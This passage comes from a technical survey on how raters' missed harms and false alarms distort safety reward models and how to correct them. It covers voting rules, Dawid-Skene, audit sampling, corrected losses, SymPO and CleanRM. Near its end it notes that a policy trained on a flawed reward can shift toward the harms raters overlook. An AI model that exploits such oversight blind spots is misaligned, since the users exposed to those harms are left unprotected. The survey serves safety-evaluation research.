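| At least one of three | 6% | 6% | 0.88 |
| At least three of five | 32% | under 0.1% | 0.68 |
| At least two of five | 9% | 0.4% | 0.91 |

The rule for combining ratings also affects the reward model. When the model is trained on one rater's labels, its 50% cut-off corresponds to an actual 83% probability of harm. Training on majority votes lowers this only to 77%, while training on labels from the any-flag rule lowers it to 50%.

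Because false alarms are much less likely than misses, a response flagged by two of five raters has a 76% probability of being harmful, yet a majority vote passes it. The Dawid-Skene model would flag it, because it weighs flags and passes by the estimated error rates. This weighting probably explains the model's advantage in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which compared the two methods on simulated votes. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote, and 8.7 to 10.8 points more often when the simulated raters missed more than they raised false alarms. The simulated votes were independent, as the model requires.

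With real raters, the model can be far too confident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to DICES, two sets of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The model's confidence was above 99% for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other, because it treats every vote as independent evidence. With the error rates above, four flags from ten raters would make a response 99.5% likely to be harmful, even though the other six raters saw nothing wrong with it. The votes may reflect a real disagreement about the guidelines, which the model cannot represent because it assumes each item has one true label.

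### A shared blind spot

Now suppose the raters' errors are correlated. Of the 50 harmful responses in the batch, 20 contain a subtle harm that no rater recognises, so raters flag these 2% of the time, the same rate as for benign responses. They flag almost all of the other 30. Each rater still has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
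| Chance that a second rater repeats a flag | 38% | 60% |
| Harm missed by a majority of three | 35% | 40% |
| Harm missed when any flag counts | 6% | 38% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate of the miss rate | 40% | 1% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate of the prevalence | 5% | 3% |

Neither voting rule helps much, and the any-flag rule catches a few of the subtle cases only by chance. The raters agree more often than before, although none has become more accurate. The Dawid-Skene model infers skill from this agreement and classifies the 20 subtle responses as benign. An expert who correctly flagged them would therefore look like a poor rater, with an estimated false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 2%.

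With four or more raters, there are more frequencies than unknowns, so a developer can test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that the test may have little power and that a poor fit can have other causes. In this example, the model fits perfectly with any number of raters because the raters treat subtle harm exactly like benign text.

Repeated ratings can distinguish the earlier Worlds C and D only if raters miss harmful answers independently of one another. World C has two harmful answers about drug doses, and raters catch both. World D has 20, and raters miss 18. With three independent raters, two answers would get three flags each in World C, while about five answers would get a single flag each in World D. But if every rater in World D catches the same two answers and misses the same 18, the ratings are identical to those in World C.

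Raters seem likely to make related errors in practice. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes research in which a second person searching the same images for rare targets was little help, because when one searcher missed a target the other tended to miss it too. Chen and Howe studied the Australian screening programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. This gives the same result as a majority of three but takes less work. With independent raters like those above, the third would need to read only 61 of 1,000 responses.

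Raters may also share a blind spot because they consult the same AI model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one platform used language models to cheat on a summarising task. If raters copy a model's verdicts, scoring them by agreement rewards the copying. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore collect verdicts from a language model and measure only the agreement between raters that these verdicts do not explain. The method worked when workers copied some or all of their answers, as long as the model used for the check resembled the one they copied. It does not address harm that raters overlook without using AI.

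### When larger majorities do worse

A majority vote can miss more harm than a single rater, even if the raters' errors are independent. If each rater misses 60% of harm, a majority vote of three misses 65%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a real case in data from an earlier experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous "blast" cells or not. The students knew what share of the images showed blasts but got no feedback during the main task. When that share was 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and the miss rate rose as the number of people voting grew from one to three, five and seven. When the share was between 25% and 75%, larger groups had fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

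If all students and images were alike, a majority of seven would miss about 52%, so the increase would be small. More importantly, collecting seven ratings instead of one brought no improvement.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these were blasts. The other third were gold-standard images, on which participants immediately learned the right answer. The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the gold-standard images, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

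The table shows results when 20% of the images with feedback were blasts. When 50% were blasts, people missed fewer of the blasts among the other images but raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer.

| Labels | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's probabilities, recalibrated | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
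| Nine people's recalibrated probabilities, averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same averages, recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

Averaging nine people's original probabilities gave a much lower miss rate than counting nine yes-or-no answers. A person who says 45% and one who says 1% both count as "no" in a vote, but an average preserves the difference.

Recalibration replaces a probability with one that better matches how often such answers are right:

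new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the gold-standard images. Fitting them separately for each person increased misses, perhaps because someone who often can't tell should rarely give a probability above 50% when only 20% of images show blasts. Averaging nine such cautious answers keeps the result low, even though nine people together know more than one. In one group of images with averages between 29% and 43%, about three quarters showed blasts. The second recalibration corrected this by adjusting the averages themselves.

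The errors carried over to models trained on the labels. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true labels of new images. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% mislabeled in their training data. In the 20% feedback condition, classifiers trained on the twice-recalibrated averages had the lowest miss rate. All the classifiers' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on.

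This is good evidence that developers can reduce misses by changing how they collect ratings, but it comes from one visual task in which a fifth of the images contained targets. Recalibration also works only if raters are at least slightly more suspicious of dangerous answers than of harmless ones. If they give a subtly dangerous answer the same 2% chance of being dangerous as a harmless one, no choice of α and β can separate the two.

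Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of gold-standard items. One is for feedback and includes enough positive cases to counter the raters' bias. The other is for measuring performance, so its proportion of positive cases should match that of the real data.

### Checking only the flags

A developer can get raters' error rates from gold labels without assuming that raters err independently. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* points out that once the developer knows a rater's error rates, the relation between that rater's flags and the truth holds regardless of how the other raters behave. The rates must still be the same for all content.

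Experts who check only the flagged responses have few to read, and they can estimate the rater's false-alarm rate fairly well, but not the miss rate. According to Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, medical studies usually confirm the diagnosis only for people with at least one positive test. In the original batch with a single rater, experts would read 49 responses and find 30 harmful and 19 benign, whether the rater had missed no harmful responses or 200. Between those two cases, the false-alarm rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.5%, while the miss rate rises from zero to 87%.

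A second rater can help if the two raters' errors are independent. Suppose experts confirm 18 harmful responses that both raters flagged, 12 that only the first flagged and 12 that only the second flagged. The second rater caught 18 of the first rater's 30, a miss rate of 40%. The number that both missed should then be 12 × 12 / 18 = 8, for a total of 50 harmful responses. Walter and Irwig describe the use of this "capture-recapture" method in breast-cancer screening. With the shared blind spot, however, the two raters would flag almost exactly the same harmful responses, and the estimated number that both missed would be close to zero.

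### Correcting the prevalence

Once a developer knows m and f, the share of flagged responses, q, gives the prevalence. Since q = f + Jπ,

π = (q − f) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The earlier calculation with anchor points used the same formula, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

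The correction magnifies uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give its variance when m and f are themselves estimates. In the terms used here, it is

[q(1 − q)/n + π²m(1 − m)/n_h + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n_b] / J²

where n is the number of rated responses, and n_h and n_b are the numbers of harmful and benign gold-labelled responses used to estimate m and f. With 1,000 ratings, 50 harmful gold labels and 200 benign ones, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 1% to 9%. The largest part of this uncertainty comes from f, even though f is small, because it applies to 95% of the responses. Halving J would double the standard error if the rest of the formula stayed the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the estimator indiscriminately.

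In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. After correction for test errors, the estimated prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. The false-alarm rate came from a separate study of only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom tested positive. If the false-alarm rate f is larger than the observed positive rate q, the estimated prevalence is negative, which means the error rates can't be right for these data.

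The estimator also fails when there are no flags to correct. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. If q and f are both zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero whatever the miss rate. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its form had no category for most of these bugs, and the final check didn't use the judge's scores. Human raters could likewise notice a harm and have nowhere to record it.

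### Auditing the passes

Measuring the miss rate directly requires experts to read responses that the rater passed. In the original batch, 20 of the 951 passed responses are harmful. Experts who audited 100 of the passed responses at random would find two of these on average, and in about one audit in nine they would find none.

Suppose the experts read half of the passes, 475 responses, and find 10 that are harmful. The best estimate is that the rater missed 20 in the whole batch, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 31. Since the experts have already confirmed 30 correct flags, the miss rate could range from 13/43 = 30% to 31/61 = 51%.

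That range applies only to this batch. To estimate how the rater will do on similar responses, a developer also has to allow for chance in which harmful responses the batch included, which widens the range to roughly 25% to 58%. Reading all 951 passes would not remove this added uncertainty, because the estimate would still be based on only 50 harmful responses.

Auditing suspicious passes more heavily gives a more precise estimate from the same number of expert checks. Suppose a model flags 151 passes as risky, and these contain 16 of the 20 misses. The experts read all 151 and a random 324 of the other 800, which again makes 475. Each miss they find among the 324 counts as 800/324, or about 2.5, misses. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 4.4 to 2.4. Reading only the risky passes would take less expert time but would overlook the remaining four misses.

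*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of entering the sample rises with its number of views and a model's risk score. Every item has some chance of selection, and the estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

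Sampling risky items too heavily makes estimates less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items contained violations, selecting items in proportion to their risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few unlikely selections then carried very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but became less precise.

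For AI developers, the obvious source of risk scores is a reward model trained on the same raters' flags. Such a model would probably give low scores to the harm that raters overlook. The audit would then find few misses among the passes with high scores, and most of the information about misses would have to come from the random sample of the other passes.

### Experts can be wrong too

All these calculations treat the experts' labels as correct. If experts sometimes flag benign responses, they will inflate the rater's estimated miss rate, as Hui and Walter note for medical tests. An expert false-alarm rate of only 1% would add about nine false misses to a full audit of the 951 passes, raising the estimated miss rate from 40% to 49%. A second expert should therefore review every miss the first one reports, which takes little work because there are few of them.

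An expert's own misses matter less if they are unrelated to the rater's. An expert who overlooks a fifth of all harm would confirm 24 of the rater's 30 correct flags and find 16 of the rater's 20 misses. The estimated miss rate would still be 16/40 = 40%, but the estimated prevalence would be too low, at 4%.

But experts may overlook the same subtle harm as the raters. If they confirm all 30 correct flags but find only half of the misses, they will estimate the miss rate at 25%. If they find none of the misses, they will estimate it at zero, and a larger audit by the same experts would not change the result. Pinterest validates its AI measurements against the majority vote of three people, and this check would not expose a harm that all three overlook.

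To be useful, an expert therefore needs a different way of finding harm as well as more experience. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that tests that work differently, such as an X-ray and a blood test, make independent errors. For answers about drug doses, the equivalent would be a pharmacist who looks up every dose, since another careful reader might be misled by the same confident wording as the first.

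Another option is to plant harmful errors in answers, much as contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code in the OpenAI study. If a developer multiplies the dose in a correct answer by ten, they know the result is harmful without anyone having to judge it. The share of these altered answers that raters approve is an estimate of their miss rate for that kind of harm. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of harm that the developer didn't think to plant.

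## Training with corrected losses

A developer who knows how often raters miss harm and raise false alarms can change the training loss so that the reward model learns the probability that a response is harmful instead of the probability that a rater flags it. The corrected loss needs more ratings for the same precision, and misestimating the error rates undoes part of the benefit. If the developer uses the same two rates for every response, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help with subtle harm that ranks too low. Newer methods let error rates vary or discount suspicious ratings, but the experiments on them did not test raters who mainly miss harm.

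### A loss that is right on average

Let H again be the model's loss on a response if it is harmful, and B the loss if it is benign. Ordinary training on single ratings uses H for every flagged response and B for every passed one, so it uses the wrong loss whenever a rating is wrong. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) replaced H and B with two new losses, L_flag and L_pass, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Averaged over the rating errors, the new losses equal the loss for the response's true label.

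Raters flag a harmful response with probability 1 − m and a benign one with probability f. The new losses therefore have to satisfy two equations:

(1 − m) L_flag + m L_pass = H

f L_flag + (1 − f) L_pass = B

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − f and the second by m, then subtracting, removes L_pass. The factor left in front of L_flag is (1 − m)(1 − f) − mf, which equals J. Removing L_flag in the same way gives the other loss:

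L_flag = [(1 − f)H − mB] / J

L_pass = [(1 − m)B − fH] / J

With m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, a flag counts as 1.69H − 0.69B and a pass as 1.03B − 0.03H. Raters flag a harmful response 60% of the time, so the expected weight on H is 0.6 × 1.69 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 1 and the expected weight on B is −0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 1.03 = 0, apart from rounding. For a benign response, the expected weights are 0 on H and 1 on B.

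In the original batch of 1,000, the 49 flags and 951 passes give H a total weight of 50 and B a total weight of 950, which match the true numbers of harmful and benign responses.

If raters raise no false alarms, the weights on a flag become 5/3 and −2/3, as in positive-unlabeled learning.

Natarajan and colleagues also proved that a simpler method works, which only changes how much each type of rating counts. For the rater in the batch, a pass should count 0.45 times as much as a flag. The model's 50% cut-off then correctly falls where raters flag 31% of responses. This gives the right verdicts but not the right probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to measures that suit rare classes, where one type of error may matter more than the other.

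### Negative weights and noisier training

The minus signs in the corrected loss cause the same problem as in positive-unlabeled learning. A model can keep lowering its loss by memorising the flagged responses, without learning anything useful. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even if the original loss is always positive.

The correction also magnifies chance. Whether a rater happens to flag or pass a response changes the ordinary loss by H − B, but it changes the corrected loss by (H − B)/J. To average out this extra noise, a developer needs about 1/J² times as many ratings:

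| Discrimination J | Size of the noise | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 100 times |

In repeated batches with 50 harmful responses, the total weight on H would average 50, but its standard deviation would be about 9.5.

Natarajan and colleagues report over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, so their methods can work well despite heavy noise. But an unbiased loss does not always produce the most accurate classifier. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a case, with 1,000 examples and error rates of 40% and 30%, in which a classifier did better with tuned values than with the true error rates. The choice of values mattered much less when the data had few dimensions.

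### Forward correction and a moved cut-off

Another option is to correct the model's predictions and leave the loss alone. In forward correction, the model predicts a probability of harm p̂, and the developer converts it into a predicted flag probability before comparing it with the rating:

predicted flag probability = f + J p̂

The ordinary cross-entropy loss is then lowest when p̂ equals the true probability of harm. *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014) describes an early version that adds a layer on top of the network. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) describes this layer as linear, with no constant term and with the error probabilities as its weights. After training, the developer removes the layer and uses p̂.

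Forward correction has no negative weights. The table compares the losses on one flagged response, again with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02.

| Predicted probability of harm | Ordinary loss | Unbiased loss | Forward-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| 99.9% | 0.00 | −4.76 | 0.51 |
| 99.9999% | 0.00 | −9.53 | 0.51 |

Under forward correction, a model gains almost nothing by raising its predicted probability of harm from 99.9% to 99.9999%, because raters flag even certain harm only 60% of the time. With the unbiased loss, the model can lower the loss indefinitely by becoming more confident.

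However, the developer must supply the error rates. Training cannot estimate them along with the reward model, because the earlier Worlds A and B give the same loss.

The simplest approach is to train on the flags as usual, then calculate (flag probability − f)/J or just move the cut-off. The developer can revise m and f later without retraining.

With unlimited ratings and a flexible model, all three methods lead to the same probabilities. With a less flexible model, forward correction has an advantage because it keeps flag probabilities within their true range of 2% to 60%, while an ordinary logistic model lets them approach 0% and 100%.

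How much the correction helps depends on how the developer uses the score. If the probability of passing is the only reward and training is group-relative, the correction changes nothing, since the advantages were already right. It matters more when the developer adds the log-odds to a helpfulness score. In the earlier example, a harmful but thorough answer scored 4.6 and a polite refusal scored 4.4. If the corrected model gives the refusal a 1% probability of harm and the harmful answer 99%, the refusal scores 5.1 and the harmful answer 0.4.

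But such confident scores depend on small differences in flag rates. Responses with a 90% and a 99% probability of harm have flag probabilities of 54% and 59%. With 100 ratings of similar responses, the standard error of the flag rate is about 5 percentage points, so the two are hard to distinguish from the ratings.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

If the true miss rate is 0.40, raters flag a response that is certainly harmful 60% of the time. A developer who assumes a different miss rate would calculate its corrected probability of harm as (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.98 − assumed miss rate).

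| Assumed miss rate | Corrected probability for certain harm | True probability of harm at the 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.53 | 33% |

If the assumed error rate is too low, the correction is incomplete but still better than using no correction, which would put the cut-off at 83%. The results look normal because 0.74 is an ordinary probability. If the assumed rate is too high, the mistake is visible because the value is 1.53, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

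That warning appears only if the data contain a kind of response that is nearly certain to be harmful. If the most suspicious kind had a 60% probability of harm, raters would flag it 37% of the time, and a developer who assumed a miss rate of 0.6 would calculate a 92% probability of harm, which is plausible and so would trigger no warning.

The choice of method also determines whether the developer sees the warning. With the unbiased loss, the loss would fall without limit as the predicted probability of harm approached 100%, which is hard to overlook. Forward correction hides the problem because p̂ can't exceed 100%, so the model would predict certain harm for every response that raters flag at least 40% of the time, including some with only a 66% probability of harm. A developer who uses forward correction should therefore check whether raters flag any group of responses more often than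 1 − m, the highest flag probability the model can predict.

A wrong false-alarm rate can do more damage when harmful responses are rare. Assuming f = 0.05 instead of 0.02 would give H a total weight of about −2 in the batch of 1,000, as if it contained a negative number of harmful responses.

### Losses that need no error rates

Symmetric loss functions tolerate rater errors without any correction, but only if both error rates are equal. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels add up to the same constant for every prediction. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, since this sum is 1.4 at a predicted probability of 50% and 4.6 at 99%. The sigmoid loss is symmetric. It equals 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is the model's score in favour of the recorded label. It never exceeds 1, so a single wrong label can't dominate training.

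Ghosh and colleagues prove that such losses tolerate equal error rates. If raters mislabel a share ε of both classes, then

average loss on the ratings = (1 − 2ε) × (average loss on true labels) + εK

As long as ε is below one half, the model with the lowest loss on the ratings also has the lowest loss on the true labels. With equal error rates, a flexible model trained with cross-entropy on unlimited ratings would also put the 50% cut-off in the right place. Symmetric losses help with less ideal models. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites work showing that even mild noise with equal error rates can leave simple, typically linear, models little better than guessing.

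For single ratings with unequal error rates, the same algebra shows that the loss on harmful responses is multiplied by 1 − 2m and the loss on benign ones by 1 − 2f. With m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, these factors are 0.20 and 0.96, so a missed harm counts about a fifth as much as a false alarm in training. A model that minimises errors under these weights flags a response only if it is more than 83% likely to be harmful, the same threshold as with uncorrected cross-entropy. If m is above one half, the first factor is negative, and training favours passing harmful responses.

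Ghosh and colleagues show that the developer can restore the balance by multiplying the loss on passed responses by (1 − m + f)/(1 − f + m). Here that weight is 0.45, the same as in the simpler method above, so the developer again has to know m and f.

Some symmetric losses can provably tolerate error rates that vary from response to response, as long as every rate is below one half and the classes are perfectly separable. Raters who miss 80% of subtly harmful responses violate the first condition.

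### SymPO and robust DPO

Symmetric losses are better suited to comparisons, because errors that depend only on position are equivalent to symmetric errors. Nishimori and colleagues based SymPO on this fact. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable the policy makes it than the original model did. SymPO keeps this score but replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one.

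The first test of the losses used 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the higher digit as the better response. With 40% of the labels swapped at random, a model trained with the sigmoid loss picked the higher digit in 68.8% of new pairs, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss. Without swaps, the two were nearly equal, at 91.2% and 89.8%.

They then trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and, separately, 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated scores. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each new response was more helpful than a reference response. The table shows the percentage of new responses it judged more helpful.

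| Method | Anthropic, no swaps | Anthropic, 40% swapped | UltraFeedback, no swaps | UltraFeedback, 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Loss from ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, ramp loss | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss did better than DPO throughout, but about half of its lead was already there without any swaps. Its advantage may therefore come partly from errors in the original labels or from something unrelated to noise.

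Robust DPO (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the unbiased loss to comparisons. Although Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true error rate, it did no better than ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that the correction adds noise. With 40% of labels wrong, the corrected loss is three times the loss on the recorded choice minus twice the loss on the opposite choice.

These experiments swapped labels equally often in both directions and judged responses by helpfulness, so they did not test missed harm.

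In theory, a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid loss could still help with some missed harm in comparisons. In the earlier example with a miss rate of 55%, the refusal wins 52% of comparisons with the harmful answer, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the harmful answer higher. The sigmoid loss roughly counts the recorded choices that disagree with the scores. If the developer collects all pairs equally often, the best scores under this loss match the majority choice in each pair, so they rank the refusal higher. Once the miss rate passes 57%, the harmful answer wins most comparisons, and the sigmoid loss ranks it higher too.

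Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric loss can recover the order of responses but not the size of the differences between them. A developer needs those differences to add the safety score to a helpfulness score.

### Error rates for each response: CleanRM

A correction can move a missed overdose above alarming but benign text in the harm ranking only if it uses different error rates for different responses. Single ratings alone aren't enough to determine these rates. CleanRM (Pan et al., October 2026) gets them from a small set of gold labels.

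The method first trains a network to estimate the error rates. In the terms used here, each round has four steps:

1. The network reads each rated response and predicts a miss rate m(x) and a false-alarm rate f(x) for it.
2. The method turns each rating into a corrected one, (rating − f(x)) / J(x), where a flag is 1, a pass is 0 and J(x) is 1 − m(x) − f(x). With the error rates from the batch, a flag becomes 1.69 and a pass −0.03.
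3. It matches the rated responses to the gold-labelled ones as cheaply as possible, a calculation called optimal transport. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the corrected rating is close to the gold label.
4. It adjusts the network to make the total cost of the matches smaller.

Once each response's error rates have been estimated, a second network, the reward model, learns from the original ratings with the unbiased loss, which uses those rates.

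Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones under strong assumptions. Each response must be matched only with gold-labelled responses that are increasingly similar to it, and each such neighbourhood must contain both harmful and benign examples. The proof also uses separate average corrected ratings for harmful and benign responses, but a developer can't observe these averages from the ratings. For example, if half of the responses in a neighbourhood are harmful and raters flag 31% of them all, the rates could be m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, or m = 0.50 and f = 0.12.

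Training the reward model doesn't require knowing which pair is right, because both pairs give the neighbourhood a corrected probability of harm of 50%, and the average corrected loss depends only on that probability. However, the gold labels need to show how common harm is among responses of each kind.

In principle, this could distinguish the earlier Worlds C and D, in which 2% and 20% of the advice on drug doses was harmful but raters flagged 2% in both. If experts checked a random 5% of 1,000 responses, they would see about five answers on doses. In World D, the chance that none of the five was harmful would be one in three. With 100,000 responses, they would see about 500 such answers, of which around 100 would be harmful in World D.

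Even then, the correction would be noisy. Raters in World D catch only a tenth of the harmful dose advice, so J(x) is 0.1 and each flag counts as 10H − 9B. Training directly on the gold labels may be better for the harms that raters miss most.

### CleanRM's results

Pan and colleagues used three datasets of single ratings: HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which mainly concern quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has grades for the severity of harm. They converted the original scores into two classes, which they treated as the truth. They then set aside 5% of the training data as gold labels and flipped some of the other labels, with a probability that depended on an ordinary reward model's prediction for the response.

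The table shows R² on unaltered test labels. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always predicted the average would score 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction, constant rates | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| TrainRef, the best of 20 alternatives | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM, one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
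| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the error rates vary made the largest difference. But the version with one error rate also assumed that both types of error were equally common, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the rates. The unbiased loss has negative weights but still beat forward correction here.

CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on every dataset, though several alternatives had a lower mean absolute error. All three measures penalise a model whose ranking is right but whose probabilities are off. Simply moving the cut-off would fix much of that problem, so the results give little information about how much CleanRM improves the ranking.

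In further tests, Pan and colleagues varied the two average error rates from 5% to 20%, keeping them equal. On UltraFeedback, more gold labels helped most when errors were common, and the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the full gold set. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² stayed above 0.80 in every combination.

The reward models were also used to train policies. With Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, was 66.5% after ordinary reward modelling, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. The AI judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%.

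The experiments did not test whether CleanRM recovers harm that raters miss. The flips on PKU-SafeRLHF were artificial, and the results don't separate misses from false alarms. If the original annotators overlooked some harm, the gold and test labels contain the same mistakes.

### Discarding or discounting suspect ratings

SelectiveRM, an earlier method that Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, uses no gold labels. It also relies on optimal transport, but matches ratings to the reward model's own predictions for similar responses. The developer chooses what share of the ratings to keep, and the method leaves the worst-fitting matches out of training. It worked best when that share was roughly the share of correct labels, so the developer needs some idea of the overall error rate.

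SelectiveRM assumes that when similar responses have conflicting ratings, the unusual ratings are wrong. For subtle harm that raters usually miss, the unusual ratings are the correct ones. As with the earlier method that compared neighbouring responses, these few correct flags would look like errors, so SelectiveRM would tend to discard them and train on the misses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail when errors resemble consistent, correct patterns, but they present this as an adversarial scenario.

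In their own experiments, SelectiveRM raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.642 to 0.772. They again flipped labels artificially and treated the originals as correct.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, take a different approach, using an AI judge to estimate the probability D that a rater's choice between two responses reflects a cognitive bias. In the Bradley-Terry model, they multiply the lead of one response over the other by

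β = σ(k(θ − D))

where σ is the logistic function, θ sets the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose influence, and k sets how sharply it does. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, β is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8. At the start of training, when the scores are about equal, one trustworthy choice therefore outweighs three suspicious ones.

The test used questions designed to provoke reasoning errors, such as letting an initial number influence an estimate. The training data favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On a dataset of about 29,000 questions, a model trained with the usual fixed β of 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained with the judge's estimates. The original model had scored 42.4%.

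This experiment is the most similar to missed harm because most of the choices were wrong and all the errors went in one direction. A symmetric loss would have failed because it follows the majority. But the researchers simulated the biased choices and did not study harmful responses.

The benefit also depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. Correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias for calibration, because for some biases its verdicts tended to be the opposite of the correct ones. An AI judge that misses the same subtle harms as the raters would presumably bring little improvement.

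### What each method assumes

Each method uses something other than the ratings to supply the information they lack, and its experiments test errors that differ from those of raters who mostly miss harm.

| Method | Source of the missing information | Errors in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss, forward correction or moved cut-off | Error rates that are known and the same for all responses | Random label flips |
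| SymPO | An assumption that errors don't depend on content | Random swaps, equally common in both directions |
| CleanRM | Gold labels for similar responses | Artificial flips that vary by response |
| SelectiveRM | The overall error rate, and an assumption that unusual ratings are wrong | Artificial flips |
| Horter and colleagues' method | An AI judge that can recognise the bias | Simulated choices that mostly favour the biased answer |

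A developer could test the methods for single ratings more directly by adding errors to a set of gold-labelled responses, 5% of which are harmful. The developer could remove the flags from 80% of the subtly harmful responses and 23% of the obviously harmful ones, then flag a quarter of the benign responses that sound alarming. The most useful measure would be how often the trained model still ranks subtly harmful responses as safer than benign ones that sound alarming.

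## What happens when a policy is trained on the flawed reward

If raters' errors are random, training a policy on their verdicts still reduces harm, but more slowly. If raters overlook particular kinds of harm, the policy can shift toward those kinds, and the miss rate then rises during training. Experiments with automatic checks show this clearly. The evidence from human raters is weaker, because the best-known study of question answering trained mostly on questions the model had no way to answer.

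### Random errors slow training

Suppose a policy answers the same prompt many times, and a share h of its responses are harmful. Each response earns 1 if the rater passes it and 0 if the rater flags it. With class-conditional errors, a benign response earns 1 − f on average and a harmful one earns m. The difference between these averages is J = 1 − f − m.

Group-relative training subtracts the group's average reward, (1 − h)(1 − f) + hm, which simplifies to 1 − f − Jh. On average, this leaves

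benign response: (1 − f) − (1 − f − Jh) = Jh

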